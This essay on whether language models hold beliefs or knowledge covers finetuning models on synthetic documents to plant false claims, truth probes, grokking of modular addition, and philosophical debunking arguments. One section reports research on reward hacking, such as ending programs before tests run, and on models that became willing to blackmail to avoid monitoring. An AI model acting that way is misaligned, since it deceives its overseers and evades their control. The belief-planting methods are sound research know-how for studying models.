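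A model that has learned the claim should answer "450°F" when asked for the right temperature. Slocum and colleagues tested whether it would also use the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the planted claim or the truth. For most kinds of claim, the answers usually fitted the planted claim.

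They also planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In one case, the model considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, and settled on 450°F. Making the model think longer did not consistently weaken the planted claims, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may only show that nobody had trained it to use extra thinking to question its assumptions.

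### Prompts and edits

Slocum and colleagues compared finetuning with two methods that take less computation. For the first, they had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions asserting the claim, then gave the most effective set to an unaltered model.

The second method, AlphaEdit, changes a fact in the weights directly. It treats a matrix of weights, W, in one layer as something like a lookup table. A pattern of activations k, for "the optimal temperature for cake baking", goes in, and a pattern that favours "350°F" comes out. AlphaEdit looks for a change to the matrix, Δ, such that

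(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK₀ = 0,

where v is a pattern that favours "450°F" and K₀ contains activations recorded on 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition keeps the layer's response to that text the same, to protect the rest of what the model has learned.

Editing did badly on nearly every test. It often changed one aspect of a claim without the others. For example, the edited GPT-J directed tourists to Rome but did not name the Eiffel Tower as a tower there. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short sentences with a simple subject and object, and the planted claims were whole stories. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short enough to edit in, but it doesn't identify the amendment.

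Prompting did much better. Prompted models used the planted claims in distant tasks about as readily as finetuned ones, and differed from them only when challenged. One planted claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment in August 2022 to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, though in fact 59% had rejected it. When the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted model said that the amendment had been defeated, while the finetuned model repeated that it had passed, "according to verified information".

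They also had a second language model argue against the planted result over four turns. The finetuned model defended it by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented story. The prompted model eventually apologised and admitted that its account did not make sense.

### Which claims held

Finetuned models abandoned planted claims mainly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a passage that contained it. The best predictor of success in planting a claim was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

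The researchers then looked inside the models with ordinary truth probes, which classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But the probes gave similar results for prompted models, which dropped the claims when challenged. Such a probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, as one may have done with Frodo and the Ring. In line with this, telling the models to doubt their training lowered the probe's readings more for prompted models than for finetuned ones.

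In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. They searched for a single direction that would mark the planted falsehoods as false and true statements, including the planted ones, as true. The direction they found marked most of the planted falsehoods as false.

| Kind of planted claim | Example | When challenged | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
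| Event after the model's training data ends | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Mostly held | All passed as true |
| Earlier event | The Kansas amendment passed | Mostly held | 3 of 5 passed as true |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Marked as false |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way | Marked as false |

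The result in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real events were surprising and even the original model tended to favour the false versions. The strict probe's successes also do not prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe flagged, because the probe's direction partly tracked how unusual or hypothetical something sounded, and the synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising.

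Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" surfaced in its middle layers as it produced an answer. A finetuned model showed little sign of these words for its own planted claim but plenty for other false claims, so training had not made it accept false claims in general. However, the finetuned models lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts.

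### What the training does not explain

Training on 40,000 documents that gave the temperature as 450°F fully explains where the model's answer of 450°F came from. The simplest alternative to attributing belief is that the model has stored the documents' wording and reproduces it whenever the topic comes up. Some behaviour fits this explanation well. A model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Another, trained on the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, cited the effect's invented discoverer when advising a university on its finance courses.

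Questions that the training documents never covered can help distinguish belief from recall. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, training a model on the news that astronomers discovered a planet in 2025 might make it more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. Merely storing the sentence about the planet would not have that effect.

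Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied their diversity, with the least diverse set only paraphrasing the original description. Models trained on paraphrases answered direct questions as the others did, but were much less likely to apply the claim elsewhere. Two models can therefore assert the same falsehood equally readily but differ in whether they apply it to a task such as programming an oven. The explanation that a model was trained to say so fits both models, so it gives no reason to expect this difference. Someone who thinks the models are only recalling text could reply that diverse documents cover more topics, so some questions that seemed distant may have resembled a training document.

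Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, controlled for resemblance more carefully. They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with one of six beliefs about themselves. Three of the beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the other three were their opposites. The reactions almost never named the belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, which also covered matters absent from the training, such as how a person copes and what they remember. Each question offered six answers, one for each belief.

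Models chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of these other questions, up from 17%. If a model had learned only the wording, its answers should have changed in no particular direction, and if it had picked up a gloomy tone, it should have chosen all three negative beliefs more often. Tone explained part of the change, but the trained belief made up about half of the replies with the right tone, and tone alone would give a third. In one model where Wu and colleagues checked, the trained belief gained 15 percentage points even on the one-third of questions where the reply expressing it had the smallest advantage in resembling the training text.

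The training also affected how models handled factual questions they could answer correctly. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable said "I don't know" three to six times as often as those trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable. Wu and colleagues had predicted this from a theory of human depression. We would expect it if the models had acquired a belief about being incapable, but not if they had only stored text about late buses. Any such belief may be less personal than "I am incapable", however. The models' judgements about other people shifted by similar amounts, even for someone who never appeared in the training, so "people are incapable" fits much of the evidence equally well.

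*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations shifted its answers less as the questions moved further from the training topics, though the training still affected its results on a test of gender bias. A perfectly integrated belief would affect everything it was relevant to, however different the wording, and planted beliefs do not seem to be that well integrated.

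Pretending is a stronger alternative explanation than recall, because someone who pretends well will also draw the conclusions that follow from the claim. Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a planted claim was true, and it scored well on many of the same tests. They then described situations in which acting on the falsehood would cause real harm. The pretending model mostly abandoned the subtle claims and the false recent events, while the finetuned models kept to them much more often. This is close to the test Friedman and Duede want for distinguishing belief from acceptance, since it raises the practical stakes without changing the evidence.

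In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations that asserted the planted claim, but began with an instruction saying that the claim was false and that the model must pretend otherwise. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. So training on text that asserts a claim can produce a model that believes it or one that has only learned to pretend when instructed. We need to know which of these the training produced to predict what the model will do next, and "it believes the claim" is a short way of describing the first. In Dretske's terms, the training documents are a structuring cause. They explain why the model has a state that makes it write 450°F into a recipe, and the state explains why it does so on a particular occasion.

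Knowing how a model was trained sometimes undermines the evidence that it holds a belief. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They then rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never naming the prompt as its source. The model's later silence about the source is therefore poor evidence that it takes the claim for its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger say this makes their results harder to trust. Slocum and colleagues never rewarded their models for programming ovens, so their results do not have this problem.

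### Pressure and later training

Whether a model believes a claim may depend on how firmly it holds it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, point out that people readily give up the belief that a friend lives in Germany when someone says he has moved, but protect beliefs that much else depends on. They tested 16 models on five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, and looked for conversations that would make the models give them up. Some conversations worked, although the newer models resisted longer. In one, the user got the model to agree that friends should trust each other and then insisted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain, which some models accepted.

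Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the claims are not core beliefs for these models. It is weaker evidence about belief in general, because they searched for conversations that would persuade the models, and a model may agree with a user without changing what it takes to be true. But it does suggest a fairer standard for planted claims. If a model can be talked out of the claim about Madrid, talking it out of a planted claim does not show that it never believed that claim. Slocum and colleagues compared finetuned models with the original model and found that the finetuned models often gave up a planted claim when a search tool returned a detailed page contradicting it. For most kinds of claim, the original model gave up the truth about as often when the tool returned a false page.

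*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) raises a harder problem for planted beliefs. It studies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes become worse in other ways, such as being willing to blackmail someone to avoid being monitored. Other researchers had found that the bad behavior largely stops spreading in this way if the training prompt says that reward hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny confirmed this and asked whether planting the same idea in the model beforehand would also work.

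They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it in debate. They then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents. Its four training runs ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models' five runs.

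Planting an idea could change what a model learned from later training if the idea was new to the model. A model trained on documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association but, at this scale, do not remove one the model already has. They tested only one base model and one set of problems.

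This is good evidence that passing the behavioural tests doesn't guarantee that a claim has replaced everything opposed to it. It is less clear that the model lacked the belief. Someone who believes that flying is safe may still panic on a plane, and may come to fear airports as well. We would say that her belief has not changed her fear, and we would still cite it to explain why she recommends flying to her friends. Later training also changes a model's weights directly, without any reasoning about what reward hacking means, so there was little reason to expect one belief to control the result. The claim was also partly about what is acceptable, which makes it a poor guide to beliefs about cakes or votes.

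### Believing false testimony

Suppose a girl's grandfather tells her that carrots let people see in the dark, and she eats several before a walk at night. We would still say she believes that carrots work, even though we know exactly why she says so, because the belief explains how her grandfather's remark led her to eat them. We can reject a belief because it came from false testimony without doubting that the person holds it.

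A finetuned model resembles the girl in that it accepts plausible claims more easily than absurd ones and uses what it has accepted. It differs in how little the source matters. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims in the documents to respected institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and it made no difference. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A similar warning from her grandfather would presumably have led the girl to leave the carrots alone. The models could recognise such documents as false when asked about them, but training on them still planted the more plausible claims about as well as before. The notice weakened only the claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

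This is likely because the training rewards only the prediction of text. A model that expects "450°F" will better predict the wording of a document about hot ovens no matter who wrote it, and a warning at the top does not change the words that follow. Ignoring the source and the warning is a serious defect in a way of forming beliefs, and a philosopher who thinks that a belief must be sensitive to evidence from the start could refuse to call the result a belief. But the same models do respond to contrary evidence in conversation, and we do not usually deny that gullible people have beliefs.

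The planted falsehoods cannot be knowledge, because nobody can know something false. They also support Kornblith's view that knowledge adds nothing to the explanation of a single action. A model that wrongly believes the temperature should be 450°F and one that rightly believes it should be 350°F will each write that temperature into the oven's code, and in both cases the belief explains the action.

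Slocum and colleagues also planted 20 true claims, and a model that believed those would be right. But the same procedure planted the 20 false claims, and the model had no way of telling that some of its new sources were accurate. In that experiment, the process that produced the model's beliefs was as likely to plant a false claim as a true one.

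## Modular addition, where training and mechanism are both known

Slocum and colleagues knew every document they had used to plant a false claim, but they could not explain step by step how the finetuned model arrived at 450°F. Researchers know everything that a tiny network that learned modular addition was trained on and, to a large extent, how it works. It is therefore a good test of the idea that once we know how a network came to behave as it does, we have no reason left to say it believes or knows anything.

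The network does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. To add two numbers modulo 113, we divide their ordinary sum by 113 and keep the remainder. So 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

### From memorising to adding

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, so we can list every possible input with its correct answer. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it indicated that 61 comes after 60.

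The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it seemed to have memorised a list. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". A memorised list cannot produce it, because the list has no answers for pairs it omits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a network that has learned the rule for adding modulo 5 can work out that 2 + 4 is 1 without having seen that pair.

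Grokking in these networks depended on weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training so that only those that help to reduce the error stay large. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks kept memorising and never generalised.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm by studying the trained weights and activations. The network places each number on a circle. If 113 numbers are equally spaced around it in order, 60 is at an angle of about 191° and 70 is at about 223°. The angles add up to about 414°, which is the same position as 54° because a full turn returns to the start, as on a clock face. The number at 54° is 17, the remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113.

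The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the angles of the two inputs, a and b, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

where w is the angle between one number and the next. It then compares the result with every possible answer, c, by computing

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

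A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 60 + 70, that happens when c is 17. But with the numbers in order around a single circle, 18 would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers are arranged differently. On circle k, each number is k places further round than the one before, so w = 2πk/113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the five cosines to get a score for each answer. If all five count equally, three of the possible answers to 60 + 70 score as follows:

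| Answer | Circle 14 | Circle 35 | Circle 41 | Circle 42 | Circle 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On circle 14, the number 25 is right next to 17 and scores almost as well. The other circles rule it out.

A sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network did much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the network's loss by 70%, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change. This explanation is more thorough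 than any that exists for Othello-GPT.

They took the same measurements throughout training and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. It then built the trigonometric algorithm gradually, up to about pass 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose sharply only afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Anyone judging the network by its answers at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had learned only a list.

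*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in networks of a different design that had trained on many wrong answers. These networks were only 0.40% accurate, but an idealised network built from the angles in their weights was 95.8% accurate. It would be an overstatement to say that the original networks could add. Still, "memorised" and "learned the rule" can sometimes both describe the same network.

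### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks may add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and reported that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could produce a different algorithm, the "Pizza".

A network that uses the Pizza also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. These midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 6 on a clock, so the network can get the answer from the line. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.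 Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the networks. When they left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of all pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

Later researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks and examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that its first layer of neurons received nearly the same flat disc of halfway points as in a Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues misdescribed the step between the angles of the inputs and the angle of the sum, but their findings about the circles, the scores and the effects of removing frequencies would still hold. Even for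 a network this small, then, the mechanism is known only in the sense that researchers agree about most of it.

### What we know when we know the training

Nanda and colleagues trained a network that answered the training pairs correctly after both 1,400 and 14,000 passes. It relied on memory at the earlier point and on an algorithm at the later one. The objective and the data were the same throughout, so knowing them is not enough to establish what a network has learned. Weight decay explains why the algorithm eventually replaced memorisation, because the algorithm needs less total weight than a memorised list. But weight decay was also applied from the start, so knowing that it was used does not show which method the network relied on at either point.

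People who say that a network's training history is fully known could mean only that they know the objective, which for a language model could be as little as "predict the next token". They may also have all the data, know which of it shaped a particular answer, or even have a record of every change to every weight.

Knowing which data shaped an answer is often more useful than having all the data. Suppose a network trained on 60 + 70 = 17 gives that answer. If it memorised the pair, retraining it without that example should remove the answer. If it uses circles, retraining it without the example should make no difference, because thousands of other pairs would still put the numbers in the right places. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers often confuse what would happen if we reshuffled the data and trained again with how each example influenced the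 model from one particular run. The answers can differ because examples that come later in training have more influence.

A complete record of the weights throughout training would determine exactly what the final network does, but we would learn very little from reading it. Nanda and colleagues' network has over 200,000 weights, which training updated 40,000 times, so the record would contain more than eight billion changes. A reader would not discover any circles without looking for periodic patterns, and could easily look for the wrong ones. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar network that learned to multiply modulo 113. The network's algorithm had seemed much messier than the one for addition because researchers had analysed it with a tool suited to addition. With the right tool, they could see that the network in effect writes each number as a power of some fixed number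 and adds the exponents.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks train, argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that we often misunderstand trained networks because we ignore how they developed. Europeans once thought that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, until naturalists considered how cuckoos had evolved and realized that the bird was being tricked. A network may likewise contain structures that, like a tailbone, were once useful but no longer do anything. Zhong and colleagues may have found some. Their Pizza networks contained extra circles that could have made up for the trouble with opposite numbers but had little effect on the final answers. They suspect that the circles helped early in training and then fell out of use. A probe would still find them in the finished network.

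Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on copies of the network saved at several points during training. She does not think this is always necessary, since people knew that hearts pump blood before they knew about evolution. It is also not enough, because showing that one thing causes another still takes an intervention.

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues go further and think that a science of AI should explain why a model developed a behaviour, treating the finished model as a snapshot of a process. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict what training will produce, correct it as it happens, and eventually design it to produce the properties they want. By this standard, even modular addition is only partly understood. Nanda and colleagues could describe each stage of training afterwards, but they had no general way to predict when a network would start to generalise.

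This is a good case for studying training, but it does not show that training history is a reason to withdraw mental ascriptions. Saphra's cuckoo example shows how history can correct a false story about what an animal is doing. But the corrected story, that the small bird mistakes the cuckoo chick for its own, still ascribes a mental state to the bird.

### Four ways to debunk

People who want to withdraw an ascription often do cite history. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, sort these debunking arguments by two distinctions. An argument may appeal to how a model was trained or to how it works now. And it may claim that a mental state is superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour, or that the mental state is excluded, because the model lacks something such a state requires. Their examples are roughly these:

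| | The mental state is superfluous | The mental state is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | A model says it has feelings because it trained on people's descriptions of theirs | A model cannot understand language, because it never learned by communicating with anyone |
| Appeal to mechanism | A model's assertions are just next-token predictions, so we need not suppose that it believes them | A model cannot feel pain, because it only multiplies matrices and has no body |

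Grzankowski and colleagues propose two tests for an argument that a mental state is superfluous. The debunking explanation must compete with the mental one, so that we cannot accept both, and it must be the better of the two.

The most popular debunking argument, that a language model "only predicts the next word", has trouble with the first test. We can explain why a woman reached for her umbrella by her belief that it was raining or by what happened in her nerves and muscles, and most people think both explanations can be true. Some philosophers think a full account of the brain would leave nothing for beliefs to explain, but they draw this conclusion about everyone. Anyone who draws it only about language models needs to explain the difference. The training objective is also compatible with a mental explanation, since predicting the next word can require the very ability in question. For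 example, being able to reason helps a model continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model might manage without reasoning, but we can't tell from its objective whether it reasons.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, make a similar point by treating next-token prediction as a way of acquiring a language. Children also learn partly by predicting what people will say, and we can't infer what someone can do with a language from how they acquired it.

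The argument also fails the second test. It is simpler because it mentions no mental states, but simplicity should decide only between explanations that are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next word" fits any output, so we could not have used it to predict which tasks a model would fail. Similarly, "it was trained to reduce its error on 3,830 pairs" is true of the addition network throughout training and gives us no particular expectation about the remaining roughly 8,900. If we say instead that the network has memorised the training pairs, we expect it to fail on the rest, and if we say that it adds the angles, we expect it to succeed.

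Debunkers sometimes reply that their explanation does make predictions, since a mere predictor of words should make mistakes when someone rewords a familiar puzzle. Grzankowski and colleagues answer, correctly, that this prediction comes from a further hypothesis, that the model is matching superficial patterns. That hypothesis is the one worth testing. "It has memorised the pairs" does compete with "it has learned to add", and it better explained the network at pass 1,400 because it covered the failures as well as the successes. Pfungst's explanation of Clever Hans worked for the same reason. To succeed, a debunker should propose a specific rival mechanism and look for it.

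### What training is said to exclude

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues made a different kind of argument, which tries to rule out mental states, in the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". As Grzankowski and colleagues report it, the text a model generates is not grounded in any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. If the argument works, "the model understood the question" is not a candidate explanation, whatever the results of the two tests for superfluity.

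Grzankowski and colleagues reply that Bender and colleagues have to prove a negative. A model may well come to represent what its readers want and believe while learning to predict human text, and later to produce answers that people prefer. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say confidently which kinds of history understanding requires.

The second reply seems a little too easy, since we can't set aside every proposed requirement merely because experts disagree about it. The first is stronger than they make it sound. Othello-GPT came to represent a board that was never in its data, and the addition network came to place numbers on circles, though its data included neither circles nor even the order of the numbers. So the absence of something from a network's training data doesn't show that the network has no model of it. This answers the claim about models of the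 world, but it does much less to answer the claim about intentions to communicate, because neither network has anyone to communicate with, and a network could represent a reader's wishes without intending to tell the reader anything.

Gomes and Shyam respond to a related argument, that a system without senses can manipulate words but cannot know anything about the world. Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages, but has never seen anything they talk about. Gomes and Shyam reply that none of us has direct contact with most of what we know. We work it out from other things we know, much of which we read or heard, and the texts that models train on contain centuries of such knowledge. Their reply shows that knowledge can be passed on through many people's words, but not that any particular model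 has acquired it. They say they make no positive claim about what current systems can do.

### Reports of feelings

Debunkers have a stronger case when a model says that it is lonely. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences is plausibly a complete explanation of such reports, and one that competes with the hypothesis that the model is conscious.

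This argument works for loneliness but not for the Eiffel Tower, even though the model learned to talk about both from text. The model learned to output "Paris" from text written mostly by people who knew where the tower was. If the tower had been in Rome, they would have written something else, and the model's output would have been different too. It learned to output "I feel lonely" from text by lonely people and novelists, who would have written the same things whether or not the model was going to feel anything. We should therefore expect the same reports in either case, which is enough for the debunking explanation to compete with the explanation that the model is lonely. The debunking explanation is also better, because supposing that the model really is lonely does not help us predict its next output. A lonely person and a good imitation of one would both go on to say that they miss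 their friends.

This removes a reason to think the model has feelings, but it isn't a reason to think the model has none, because a lonely model that had learned to talk this way would say the same things. The argument would be weaker if researchers found that the model's reports changed whenever they altered an internal state that was a serious candidate for a feeling, since the training text alone would not explain why the reports depended on that state.

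Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may cautiously ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models where plausible and undemanding accounts of those states apply, but that we should be much more careful about ascribing consciousness. Their example for belief is representationalism. They admit it could be an incomplete account of human belief, but say it would still pick out a simpler kind of mental state. That claim needs more argument than they give it, since some states that carry information and cause behaviour, such as those of the magnets in bacteria, don't seem to be mental.

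### Whether training can give a state its content

So far, training history has seemed to threaten attributions of mental states. On theories like Dretske's, it could instead make them true, as it did for the rat that learned to press a bar when a light was on. Beckmann and Queloz report that Mollo and Millière, like Goldstein and Levinstein, think training gives a language model's internal states functions in a similar way.

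The addition network comes close to meeting Dretske's requirements. After receiving a and b, the network has a state that varies with the angle of a + b, and this state controls which answer gets the highest score. Training strengthened the connection between the state and the answer because the state carried information about the sum, and using that information reduced the error. If a disturbance shifted the angle and the network answered 18, we could say that it had misrepresented the sum, because training selected the state to carry information about it. This would hold even for a pair that wasn't in the training data, because training selected the state for its general use.

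The rat could already see the light before its training began, so learning only had to connect an existing indicator to its behavior. The network started with random weights, so training had to create the indicator as well as connect it to the answers. This difference does not seem to matter much. If anything, the network's state owes more to what it indicates than the rat's did.

Weight decay is more troublesome for the comparison, because it responds only to the size of a weight. Training built and kept the state for the sum because of what it indicates. But the memorised answers also carried the right information about the training pairs, and the state for the sum replaced them because it used less weight. A follower of Dretske can accept this, since brains are also under pressure to save energy and nobody thinks this deprives their states of content. Still, "the network kept this state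 because of what it indicates" leaves out a large part of the explanation.

A network's history might also determine what its states are about. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and nobody can answer by pointing to the weights. The bank can say that the network learned from millions of old credit cases, and that the same program might have ended up estimating political affiliation if it had learned from other data. Cappelen and Dever argue that the content of an AI system's states depends on facts outside the system, and their discussion of Lucie's case starts from the network's causal history.

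Lucie's question also applies to addition. Suppose researchers trained a network on the positions of a wheel with 113 notches, and the same training steps gave it exactly the weights of Nanda and colleagues' network. If history determines content, one network represents numbers and the other represents notches, and studying the mechanism could not reveal the difference. If only the causal role matters, both represent whatever numbers and notches have in common. The second answer fits better with how researchers use the word "represent", since interventions would reveal the same things in both networks. But it implies that nobody should say without qualification that the network represents the number 17. It also implies that a network whose weights had come together by chance, as Swampman's body did, would represent just as much.

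### Whether it knows addition

We can describe what this network does at several levels. The lowest level consists of over 200,000 weights and the arithmetic that connects them. The next is the algorithm, with its circles and cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. In this description, each circle narrows the answer down to a small group of neighbours, such as 9, 17 and 25 on circle 14, and only the right answer is in the group on every circle. The paper compares the two circuits to computer programs that carry out the same search but store their lists differently. The highest-level description is simply that the network adds modulo 113.

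Knowing a network's algorithm does not make every more general description redundant, because a higher-level description can explain something that a lower-level one obscures. We can use the description "it adds modulo 113" to predict that Clock and Pizza networks will give the same answers, and to identify which answers would be mistakes, without knowing any trigonometry.

The remaining question is whether "it knows addition" tells us more than "it adds". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats a similar network, trained on 60% of the pairs, as an especially clear case of a system passing from memorisation to understanding, because its answers now depend on a real regularity. But it warns that nothing suggests a general grasp of arithmetic. That seems fair. Someone who knows how to add can count her change, notice that a bill is wrong, and work out what to add to 60 to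 get 130. We expect all of this when we say she knows addition. The network can only do modular addition, and it cannot even use its circles to subtract unless someone trains it further or rebuilds it. It is reliable enough to meet Kornblith's reliability requirement, but there is no sign that it has beliefs, which it would need for that reliability to give it knowledge.

So saying that the network "knows addition" adds nothing here, because it predicts only that the network will get its sums right, which we already expected of something that adds. The attribution isn't redundant because we know the training history or the algorithm. Researchers also know why a model says that cakes bake at 450°F, yet saying that the model believes this still helped to predict what it would write for a smart oven.

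## Whether a chatbot that answers correctly knows

A chatbot that answers questions about the world seems a better candidate for knowledge than the addition network, which was reliable but gave no sign of having beliefs. In January 2026, the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed an example in which a chatbot correctly says that the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama. Paul is willing to credit the chatbot with what she calls "instrumental knowledge". This requires that the answer be true, that the state behind it guide successful next-word prediction, and that the chatbot be reliable for the use someone is making of it. A chatbot that is reliable about where gardens are might have instrumental knowledge when a tourist is planning a trip, but not when a historian asks who designed them.

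Paul holds that ordinary human knowledge takes more than this, because people draw on a model of the world. She assumes that chatbots of this kind have no such model.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Paul had introduced the idea earlier with the psychologist Ilker Yildirim in *From task structures to world models* (2023), which calls ordinary factual knowledge "worldly". Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball has a mental model of how objects move and uses it to grasp this fact.

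A language model might instead reach the right answer by recognising what kind of task it has been given. Online text contains many small tasks. For example, "TL;DR" often introduces a summary, so a network that recognises the task will predict the next words better. Yildirim and Paul suggest that instrumental knowledge comes from recognising tasks in this way. In the case of the ball and the box, the task might be to judge which of two phrases is more plausible, given what people usually write.

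GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, was given the question ten times and chose the ball on the box as easier every time. When the question used "sphere" and "cube" instead, it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Someone who pictured the objects would have treated the two questions alike. Newer models may well pass this test, but the test shows that the two kinds of knowledge lead to different predictions.

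Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge by a set of abilities, so without such predictions, attributing it to a network would only redescribe the network's success. Paul's condition about an internal state could help explain that success only if researchers identify the state and show that changing it changes the answers, because every network that predicts text well has some state that guides its predictions.

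*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) focuses instead on what causes a system's answers internally, and argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state causes all the responses that the rule covers. By this standard, the addition network did not know the rule while it relied on memorised answers, even when those answers were correct, but there is a good case that the finished network does. Attributing tacit knowledge to a system does more than redescribe its answers, because two systems could give the same answers when only one of them has tacit knowledge.

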